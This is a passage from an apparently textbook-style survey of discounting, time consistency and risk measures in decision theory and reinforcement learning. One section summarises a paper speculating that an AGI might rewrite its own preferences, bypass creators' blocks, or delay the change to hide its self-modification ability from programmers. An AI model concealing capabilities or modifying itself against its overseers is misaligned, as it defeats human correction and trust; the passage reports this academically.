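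### Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

People often violate stationarity. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Experiments on people, monkeys, rats and pigeons suggest that they discount hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.

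Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler function with a similar effect. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β and δ both below 1. The factor β reduces the weight of every delayed reward, and δ works like an ordinary discount factor.

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.665 |
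| 2 | 0.810 | 0.333 | 0.632 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.100 | 0.441 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.091 | 0.419 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.083 | 0.398 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

An agent prefers $1.10 to $1 one step earlier if the weight on the later reward is more than 10/11 (about 0.909) of the weight on the earlier one. For the exponential agent in the table, this ratio is always 0.9, so it takes the $1 however far away the two rewards are. With a γ of 0.95, it would always wait for the $1.10.

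For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio is (1 + t)/(2 + t), where t is the delay before the $1. It starts at 1/2, so $1.10 one step away is worth only $0.55 and the agent takes the $1. When the $1 is nine steps away, the ratio has risen to 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. From ten steps onwards, it prefers the $1.10. The quasi-hyperbolic agent switches sooner. It takes an immediate $1 because it values $1.10 one step away at $0.73, but once neither reward is immediate, the ratio is 0.95 and it waits for the $1.10. Such reversals can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that this does not happen under exponential discounting.

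The hyperbolic agent gives a reward ten steps away about a quarter of the weight that the exponential agent does, but it gives more weight to any reward at least 34 steps away, so it is not simply the more impatient of the two.

### The chance of not surviving to collect

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and use "time preference" only for favouring earlier over later utility. An agent with no time preference might still discount a later reward because it may not survive to collect it.

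Let s(t) be the probability that the agent survives until time t. If the agent is risk-neutral and otherwise perfectly patient, a reward at time t is worth s(t) times its amount, so s is the agent's discount function. Suppose the agent faces a constant hazard rate λ, meaning that its chance of ending in any very short interval is λ times the interval's length. Then s(t) = e^(−λt) = γ^t, where γ = e^(−λ).

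An agent with a γ of 0.9 makes the same choices as a perfectly patient agent with a 10% chance of being shut down at each step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) caution in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that a constant γ may describe this risk badly if the risk depends on what the agent does. A robot that can wreck itself by driving too fast is one such case.

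In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou asked what happens if the agent does not know the hazard rate. Suppose it believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Its chance of surviving until t is the average over all possible hazard rates:

s(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k)·e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbolic function. An agent that reaches a distant step has survived all the earlier ones, which is evidence that the hazard is low. With k = 1, the expected hazard rate starts at 1 per step and falls to 1/10 after the agent survives nine steps. The function depends on the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate. If it considers every rate between 0 and k equally likely, for example, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

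Sozou's argument explains why the agent prefers the larger reward when both are far away, but it does not justify switching to the smaller one later. An agent that has learned from surviving ten steps expects a low hazard, so it still waits for the $1.10. It takes the $1 only if it ignores that evidence and returns to its original beliefs.

Fedus and colleagues built agents that discount hyperbolically, using the fact that the hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones:

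∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them. They tested it on a choice among paths, where path i takes i² steps and pays i at the end. In each episode they drew a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of what the paths were worth had a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor they tried had an error of 0.566. When they drew the hazard rate from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the advantage almost vanished, with errors of 0.235 and 0.266.

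The hyperbolic agent outperformed a strong exponential one on 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned over the same set of horizons but chose its actions using exponential discounting did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over several horizons at once, and is not evidence that choosing actions using hyperbolic discounting works better in these games.

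Exponential discounting in people may have an evolutionary source besides mortality. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, derive part of it from population growth. When a population is growing, offspring born later make up a smaller share of it, so natural selection favours having them sooner. A machine's risk of being shut down is a counterpart to mortality, but population growth has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

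### What γ does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mostly uses exponential discounting, partly because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is also the agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it takes into account. If γ is the chance of surviving each step, the horizon is the agent's expected lifetime. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With a γ of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and later rewards carry about 37% of the total weight. Another measure is the half-life, log(½)/log(γ), which is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half.

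| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Half-life, in steps | Weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Small changes to γ matter when it is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes an endless constant reward worth over 10% more. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of a step. With a γ of 0.99, an agent that acts ten times a second looks about ten seconds ahead, while one that acts once a day looks more than three months ahead. A designer who halves the length of a step has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995, to keep the agent equally patient.

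Exponential weights also make values easier to calculate. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from it, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(state) = E[next reward + γ · v(next state)]

An algorithm can start with guesses for all the values and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side of the equation. If the worst guess is wrong by 10 and γ is 0.9, the worst error is at most 9 after one round and 8.1 after two. Mathematicians call this property contraction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it gives strong guarantees that such methods converge. Hyperbolic weights do not fit the equation because the ratio between successive weights changes with the delay, so Fedus and colleagues built them from exponential ones.

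Discounting is optional in a task that ends, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. But it can still change what the agent does. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. The agent gains nothing by hurrying if the discount factor γ is 1, but with a lower γ, every wasted step reduces the discounted value of that reward.

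### When do axioms justify a fixed discount factor?

Discounting every step by the same factor makes calculation easier, but that does not show that a rational agent would do it. Pitis asks what kind of discounting follows from axioms about rational choice. Pitis applies the first four, a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to prospects. A prospect consists of a starting state and a policy to follow from there.

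Three further axioms concern plans. The agent must be indifferent between two policies if they lead to the same process from the starting state. It must rank plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after it takes that action. Finally, if it follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the switch must matter less and less as n grows.

The discount comes from the requirement that the two rankings agree. Before and after the action, the agent ranks the same later plans, and lotteries over them, in the same order. The utility functions for the two rankings can therefore differ only in scale and starting point, so the utility of taking action a in state s and then following plan Π must be

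U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(next state, Π)]

The change of starting point, R, is the reward, and the change of scale, Γ, is the discount. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action, and it may exceed 1 at some steps.

Earlier economists had ruled out discount factors above 1 because an agent that repeated the same action forever would then have utility that grew without limit. Pitis answers that such repetition may not be possible, just as a chess player cannot keep repeating the same opening move. The axioms require only that rewards be discounted in the long run. For example, factors that alternate between 1.2 and 0.5 reduce a distant reward's weight by 40% every two steps.

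Pitis also gives preferences that no fixed γ can represent. Someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but not climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. These preferences satisfy all seven axioms. Yet with a γ of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes give two of the three paths utilities of −30 and −20, which are wrong and reverse the order of the two paths.

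A fixed γ can still yield the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the best policy and the correct utility of every first action. That reward function may still rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters because a learning agent may never find the best one.

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom also lets the discount factor vary from step to step, but they keep it between 0 and 1. In their theorem, the preferences determine which objective the designer should use. A factor of 1 at every step gives total or average reward, and a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A factor that keeps returning to 0 can divide the agent's life into separate episodes.

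A fixed γ needs a stronger axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) requires the same discount factor at every step, whatever happens in it. A designer who accepts the other axioms but sees no reason for this one should let the discount vary. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which derives policies that choose partly at random, also lets it vary.

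Some goals cannot be expressed as a discounted reward that depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that should take different actions in two states, where it does not matter which action goes with which state. The right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, so rewarding each step separately cannot express the goal.

Limits on a second quantity cause a different problem. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximise profit while keeping average fuel use under a limit. It prefers a frugal plan to a more profitable one that breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed equally with a very frugal third one, both mixtures may satisfy the limit. The company then prefers the mixture with the more profitable plan, which violates the independence axiom.

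Aversion to risk can also require memory. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the other number, so that its total is always 1. It must remember the first reward to do this. A designer can provide that memory by including the first reward in the state.

### Agents that run indefinitely

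Many agents, such as those that manage a warehouse's stock or cool a data centre, have tasks with no natural end. Training them in episodes leaves any rewards after the episode ends out of the objective. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games in which rewards after a reset still counted. These agents accepted more frequent resets in exchange for higher rewards. They outperformed agents trained in episodes when both were tested on the continuing version of the tasks.

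A designer who wants to avoid discounting can use total reward or average reward. Total reward is the sum of all rewards, weighted equally. When the sum is infinite, Bowling and colleagues compare running totals, so that one policy is better than another if its expected total is higher from some step onwards. Average reward is the limit of the running total divided by the number of steps.

An agent that maximizes average reward is extremely patient. Earning nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step gives the same long-run average as earning 1 from the start. The differential value, which adds up the differences between the rewards and their long-run average, can break the tie. It is a million higher for the agent that earns 1 from the start.

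*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which maximizing discounted reward and maximizing average reward can lead to different choices. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, for an immediate reward of 1, and going right, for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, going left averages 0.2 per step and going right averages 0.4. A discounting agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.84. With a γ of 0.8, it always goes left and gets half the reward it could.

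One criticism of discounting applies to agents that cannot represent every policy, such as those that use a neural network because there are too many states to list. Under discounting, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Such a policy exists when the agent can choose its action in each state separately. But a network with limited capacity may have to accept lower value in some states to get higher value in others, so one policy may be better in some states and another better in the rest. The definition then does not determine which policy is best.

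A designer can rank policies by averaging each policy's discounted values over states, but must choose how to weight the states. Naik and colleagues object that weighting only the starting states gives too much importance to the early steps of a task that never ends. If each state is weighted by the long-run share of time the policy spends there, the average is r̄/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r̄ is the policy's average reward per step, because an agent whose starting state is drawn with these weights expects r̄ at every step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so this method ranks policies by average reward regardless of γ.

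Naik and colleagues' title overstates the case, because the discounted value from the starting states is a well-defined objective. They reject it as unsuitable for a continuing task, but it is suitable if the agent really might stop at any step, since it then equals the expected total reward over the agent's life. Dewanto and Gallagher similarly treat γ as part of the problem when rewards lose value over time or when something outside the agent's control may end the task, and as artificial otherwise.

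*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows how close the discounted and average-reward objectives are by modifying an environment to send the agent back to the start with probability 1 − γ at each step. The average reward in the modified environment is exactly 1 − γ times the discounted value in the original. Discounting is thus the right objective for a patient agent in a world that keeps restarting. The objection to it is that most continuing tasks do not restart.

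David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, some policy is best for every γ above a critical value. That policy also maximises average reward. A designer could therefore try to solve the problem by raising γ above the critical value, which is about 0.84 in the example of the two routes. But Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that designers seldom know the critical value, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

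Researchers have since made progress on both difficulties. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives a way to find policies with the best average reward by solving a discounted problem with γ close enough to 1. This addresses the first difficulty when the environment's probabilities and rewards are known, but the problem is harder for an agent that has to learn them.

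*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing the instability by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In its example, an agent loops through three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 3 on leaving A and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 per step. With a γ of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences between these values should guide the agent's choices, but they are tiny compared with the shared offset of 100, which the agent must learn separately for each state. After centring, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In the paper's experiments, agents with centred rewards could use a γ very close to 1 without performing worse.

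Wan and colleagues found that this result holds only partly in larger tasks. All five standard algorithms they tested did badly with large discount factors. Centring helped all of them, and their long-run performance fell much less sharply as γ approached 1, but it still fell. Designers of complex agents therefore still have a practical reason to choose a lower γ than their goals call for.

Average reward also has some theoretical support. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) derives from axioms an undiscounted reward measured relative to its average. But the Bellman equation for average reward lacks the contraction property, and *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) reports that existing convergence proofs for a standard family of learning methods still have restrictions that don't apply in the discounted case.

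Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think the field should change more than its discount factor. They argue that the Markov decision process, the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards, and tests divided into episodes are all poorly suited to agents that never stop learning. Switching to average reward would remove the episodes, but designers would still be looking for a single best policy.

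## Why would an agent abandon its own plan?

The hyperbolic agent in the previous section plans to wait for $1.10 instead of taking $1 one step earlier, but changes its mind once the $1 is less than nine steps away. The amounts and dates have not changed, and the agent has learned nothing new.

A time-consistent agent never abandons its own plan, because the plan it judges best now will still seem best to it when the time comes to carry it out. The way an agent weighs delays or risks can make it time-inconsistent.

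### Delays and dates

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $110 to spend over three periods. Its best plan divides the money in proportion to its discount weights, so hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 give $60, $30 and $20. In the second period, the agent has $50 left, and its weights for the two remaining periods are 1 and 1/2. It therefore spends $33 instead of the planned $30, leaving $17 for the third period.

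An agent abandons its plan because the ratio between the weights it gives to two periods has changed. Strotz proved that when weights depend on delay, plans are stable only under exponential discounting, which keeps these ratios fixed. Zero discounting is a special case of exponential discounting.

The theorem does not cover weights that depend on the calendar date. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If that day matters because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches, whereas a weight that depends on how far away the day is changes every day.

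An agent can have hyperbolic preferences at one moment without later reversing them. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, points out that someone who would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both were a year away, may still be willing to wait when the year is up. The reversal follows only if the person will also weigh delays next year the same way they weigh them today. When researchers test this condition, a substantial number of people don't meet it. An artificial agent's designer determines whether the agent meets it, and the agent does if its code measures every delay from the current step.

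Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the general condition. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

To keep to its plan, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it must not change their proportions. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. If the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, one can pick a reward for each date so that the agent prefers one reward at first and the other later.

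If weights depend only on delay, then d(2, t+1) = d(1, t). The general condition also requires d(2, t+1) = α₂ · d(1, t+1). Together, these equations imply that each weight equals the previous one divided by α₂, so the weights are exponential, which is Strotz's result.

The condition also allows hyperbolic weights if they depend on dates. An agent that always gives a reward at step t of its life the weight 1/(1 + t) never abandons a plan. It grows more patient with age. At first it takes $1 over $1.10 a step later, but from step ten onwards it waits for the $1.10. Sozou's agent, which is unsure how likely it is to be shut down, behaves this way if it learns from its own survival. Date-based weights also satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which the discount factor changes from step to step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this version to extend its results to weights that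 fall faster than exponentially.

An agent with a fixed lifetime counts all rewards equally up to a certain date and ignores the rest, so its preferences stay consistent over time. An agent with a constant horizon counts rewards up to a certain number of steps ahead, so its cutoff moves later with every step, and this can make it change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent that counts only the current and next steps can stop once to collect a reward. Stopping pays 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At every step the agent plans to stop at the next one, because that pays more, and then postpones again when it gets there. It waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with a γ of 0.9 stops at step 3.

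Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom make this mistake, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm. The value an agent loses, judged by its original weights, is at most about the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, so rounding errors in a discount factor are not a serious concern.

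### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

An inconsistent agent acts differently depending on whether it can predict its own behaviour. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses. Discounting is quasi-hyperbolic with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so the person counts a missed film at full value on the day itself and at half value on any earlier day.

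A time-consistent agent, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

A naive agent believes that its future selves will weigh costs as it does now. On the first Saturday, it compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5, or 2.5, next week, and decides to wait. On the second, it compares 5 with half of 8, or 4, and waits again. On the third, it compares 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and waits again. It then has to write the report on the last Saturday, at a cost of 13.

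A sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly, so it reasons backwards. On the third Saturday it would put the report off, because waiting counts as 6.5 and writing it then counts as 8. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore delay the report until the last one, so the agent would compare 6.5 for waiting with 5 for writing it then, and write it. On the first Saturday, the agent compares 3 for writing the report that day with 2.5 for writing it the next week. It waits, correctly expecting to write the report on the second Saturday.

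A precommitted agent removes its later options or attaches a penalty to them. Suppose the sophisticated agent can make a binding promise on the Friday before the first Saturday. All four costs are still in the future, so it halves them all and promises to write the report the next day. On Saturday morning it will wish it had not promised. Strotz remarks that this regret is to be expected, because without it the commitment would have had no purpose.

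| Agent | Expectation about its later choices | Writes the report on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Correct | First Saturday | 3 |
| Naive | Wrong | Last Saturday | 13 |
| Sophisticated | Correct | Second Saturday | 5 |
| Precommitted on Friday | Correct, and binds itself | First Saturday | 3 |

Sophistication can also make things worse. Suppose the person instead has a coupon for one of the four films, which give an immediate pleasure of 3, 5, 8 or 13. A time-consistent agent waits for the last film. The naive agent also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday it takes 8 now over half of 13. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second it would take 5 over half of 8. Foreseeing this too, it takes 3 over half of 5 on the first Saturday and ends up with the worst film. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very slight bias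 towards the present can severely harm naive agents when costs are immediate, and sophisticated agents when rewards are immediate.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game, which extends sophisticated planning to any environment that meets their mild technical conditions. They prove that there is always a policy from which no player would gain by departing alone, and a training algorithm could search for one. But there may be several such policies. In the stopping problem, the agent with a two-step horizon could settle on stopping at odd-numbered steps, for a reward of 1/2, or at even-numbered ones, for a reward of 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to choose time-consistent weights from the start.

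### How much can procrastination cost?

Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) models such stories as graphs. Each node is a stage of progress towards a goal, and each link between nodes has a cost. A naive agent counts the cost of its next link in full and multiplies all later costs by β. It takes the first link of the route with the lowest resulting total, then recalculates from the next node.

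In their first example, β is 1/2 and there are three routes. The first has links that cost 16, 2 and 2, for a true total of 20. The second costs 8, 8 and 8, and the third costs 8, 2 and 16. To the agent, these routes seem to cost 18, 16 and 17, so it sets out on the second. The second and third routes share their first link. After that link, the rest of the second route seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of the third 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, while the first route would have cost 20.

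Adding a reward at the goal makes it possible for the agent to give up. Suppose the reward is worth 7 and the goal takes two steps, the first requiring 1 unit of effort and the second 4. At the start, the agent halves both the reward and the second step's effort because they are in the future. It compares 1 + 2 = 3 with 3.5 and sets out. After one step, the remaining effort is immediate and counts in full, so the agent compares 4 with 3.5 and quits, having spent 1 unit of effort and received no reward.

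Such an agent may do better with fewer options. Suppose a student gives future effort and rewards half the weight of present ones, and must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing the course is worth 16 units. After doing nothing in the first week, the student prefers to leave both projects to the third, because 1 + 4.5 is less than 4 + 2. In the third week, the effort of 9 exceeds the halved reward of 8, so the student drops out. If the instructor sets a deadline for the first project at the end of the second week, the student finishes the course.

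Each step can multiply the cheapest remaining cost by at most 1/β, because an agent moves to a new node only if the cost of that link, plus β times the cheapest cost from there, is no more than the cheapest cost from where it stands. With β = 1/2, the cost can at most double at each step, but over many steps this still allows exponential waste. If waiting is free and the cost of finishing grows by half with each delay, the agent always sees finishing next time as 25% cheaper than finishing now. After ten delays, finishing costs about 58 times as much as it did at the start.

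Kleinberg and Oren prove that waste can grow exponentially with the size of the graph only if the graph contains a large "fan", a long chain of stages, each of which lets the agent finish the task or put it off. A task designer can therefore prevent the worst outcomes by limiting how many times the agent can delay.

These results assume that β never changes. In *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, Gravin (2016) considers this assumption too stark, because in many settings an agent with a fixed β either follows the most efficient plan or procrastinates indefinitely. Gravin instead draws a new β at random at each step. The distribution of β then determines whether the worst-case waste is exponential or constant.

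### Inferring the goals of an inconsistent agent

It is hard to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour if it abandons its plans. Software that learns preferences usually assumes that people choose what they like best, apart from random errors. It would therefore infer that someone who smokes every day while trying to quit simply likes smoking.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) instead used a model in which people may be naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. In their example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A naive agent would do this if it preferred the café from a distance but found the doughnuts too tempting up close. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated agent would. Given the observed route, their program calculates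 the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, discount rates and error rates.

In one test, an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A program that allowed for inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59, only slightly better than even, that the agent preferred the café. A program that did not allow for inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as an error. The first program's estimate rises if it assumes that random errors are rarer, so with only three observations, the result depends heavily on the initial assumptions.

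Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the routes, and temptation was the explanation they rated highest. However, the participants had seen the agent choose the café before, which made temptation a natural guess. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which discusses software meant to serve someone's interests, notes that inconsistency makes it harder to learn a person's true objective, but suggests that an artificial adviser could help by correcting the inconsistency.

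### Would an advanced AI system repair itself?

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) ask what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would do if it discovered that its preferences were time-inconsistent. They note that economists' definition of rationality allows such inconsistency, though whether preference reversals are irrational in a wider sense is disputed.

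The system would expect its future selves to act against its present wishes, so it would have a reason to change those future selves. If it discounts by 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay until a reward, it could rewrite its weights as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. A reward's weight would then depend on its date, and Lattimore and Hutter's condition would hold from then on.

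Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why the system might not repair its utility function. Its creators might have blocked such changes, or it might dislike making them. It could bind its future self in other ways, even by making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information. It might delay the repair to avoid revealing to its programmers that it can modify itself, or because it has more urgent things to do. They also consider relativity, since a system that expects to travel close to the speed of light cannot rely on a single measure of elapsed time.

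They advise programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can. This is sensible, because an inconsistent system has an extra motive to modify itself. They are less convincing when they say that a utility function that emerges unpredictably will "almost certainly" be inconsistent. They argue that most ways of discounting are inconsistent, but training does not pick a discount function at random.

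### How attitudes to risk break plans

An agent that does not discount can still abandon its plan. Suppose an agent scores its options by conditional value at risk, averaging the worst half of the outcomes. It flips a fair coin. Heads pays $100 and ends the game. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure $40 and a second flip for $100 or nothing. Before the first flip, the plan to flip again scores $50, because the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between $0 and $100. The plan to take the sure money scores $40, so the agent plans to flip again. After tails, the second flip scores $0, so the agent takes the $40.

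| Plan after tails | Possible results at the outset | Score at the outset | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $40 | 50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Flip again | 75% chance of $100, 25% chance of nothing | $50 | $0 |

Before the first flip, the agent plans to flip again if the coin lands tails. The worst half of that plan's results consists of a 25% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of $100, which averages $50. After tails, the worst half of the second flip is nothing, so the agent takes the $40. The plan had already allowed for tails, but the $100 from heads is now out of the calculation, so the same risk measure covers a different set of bad outcomes.

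An agent that maximises the expected utility of its final total never has this problem. Expected utility can be calculated in stages, by averaging the expected utilities that follow each result of the first coin. For any utility function u, a plan's expected utility at the outset is therefore ½u($100) plus half the expected utility of the choice it makes after tails. The first term is the same for both plans, so whichever choice is better after tails was already better at the outset.

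The utility must apply to the final total, so the agent generally has to remember what it has already won. A CARA agent does not need this memory, and neither does one that applies the equivalent entropic risk measure to its total winnings.

Other decision rules can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) attributes the inconsistency of two well-known rules to scores that are not linear in the probabilities. One rule subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean, and the other is cumulative prospect theory, an account of human choice that distorts probabilities. Buchak's risk-weighted utility is also nonlinear in the probabilities. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, planning to flip again after tails scores $56.25 at the outset, while planning to take the $40 scores $55. After tails, the flip is worth only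 $25, so this agent also changes its mind and takes the $40.

### The trouble with step-by-step methods

Reinforcement learning relies on working out values one step at a time. In the two-coin game, an agent could stick to its original plan by changing its risk level after the first coin. At the start, the worst half of outcomes includes everything that can happen after tails, so after tails the agent should average all the outcomes instead of the worst half. A popular method from 2015 uses this idea by adding the current risk level to the state and calculating the best action for each level, working backwards from the end. Researchers generally believed that the method would find the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

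Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this false in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. In their counterexample, the agent starts in one of two equally likely states, and a policy's score is the average of the worst half of its outcomes. The second state gives a reward of 10. In the first, a safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives 100 with a probability of 60% and −50 otherwise. Choosing the safe action scores 0 and choosing the risky one scores −14, so the best possible score is 0. The method calculates 4, however fine the grid is.

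The error comes from the order of the choices. Conditional value at risk equals the lowest average an opponent could produce by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, within a limit. The method in effect lets the agent see how much probability the opponent has moved to each state before choosing an action. If the opponent puts all the weight on the first state, the agent chooses the risky action, which averages 40. If the opponent puts less weight there, the agent may choose the safe one. A real policy has to fix its action first, and if it fixes the safe action, the opponent can force the score down to 0.

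Hau and colleagues found that the method correctly scores a fixed policy and fails only in searching for the best one. A related method for entropic value at risk, another measure that emphasises bad outcomes, fails even at scoring. They corrected its scoring formula, but the corrected version still fails at search. For ordinary value at risk, they proved that a step-by-step method does find the best policy. The failures they found contradict optimality claims in several published papers and affect applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

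### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to add the reward accumulated so far to the state. An agent can calculate conditional value at risk by choosing a target and subtracting a penalty for the expected shortfall below it. In the two-coin game, the best target at the outset is $100. After tails, taking the $40 leaves a shortfall of $60, while the second flip has an expected shortfall of $50. An agent that keeps the target therefore flips as planned. Hau and colleagues confirm that their objection does not apply to such methods. But the running total can take any value in a continuous range, even if the original problem has only a few states, so many researchers have thought these methods inefficient. The agent also takes a gamble that it would refuse if it applied its risk measure afresh.

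Nested risk measures avoid conflict by applying the measure separately at each stage. In the two-coin game, the agent first scores what can happen after each result of the first coin, then applies the same measure to those scores. It now plans to take the $40 and does so. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only risk measures built this way are time-consistent.

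The drawback of a nested measure is that it applies caution again at every stage. The plan to flip again has a 75% chance of $100, but its nested score is $0 because the agent averages the worst half of the results after tails and then does so again at the outset. Over ten coin flips, the agent would judge a plan only by its worst sequence of results, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A nested measure therefore won't work for a designer who wants the agent to care about the worst half of its final results.

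Commitment keeps an agent to its original plan, and with it the original risk measure, by removing the agent's chance to reconsider. Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities stops people from committing themselves more often, and that they will give something up to keep their options open. A designer can easily fix a policy in advance, but how well it works will depend on how well the designer anticipated what might happen.

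## How can one agent be given separate attitudes to risk and to delay?

Many choices involve risk and delay together, such as whether to accept a coin flip that will decide several years' income. The usual way to handle both is discounted expected utility. The agent applies a utility function u to what it receives in each period, takes the expectation, and adds up the periods with discount weights:

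U = E[u(c₀)] + γ·E[u(c₁)] + γ²·E[u(c₂)] + …

In this formula, the discount factor γ sets the agent's attitude to delay, while the curve u sets its attitude to risk and also affects how it spreads its income over time.

### One curve for two attitudes

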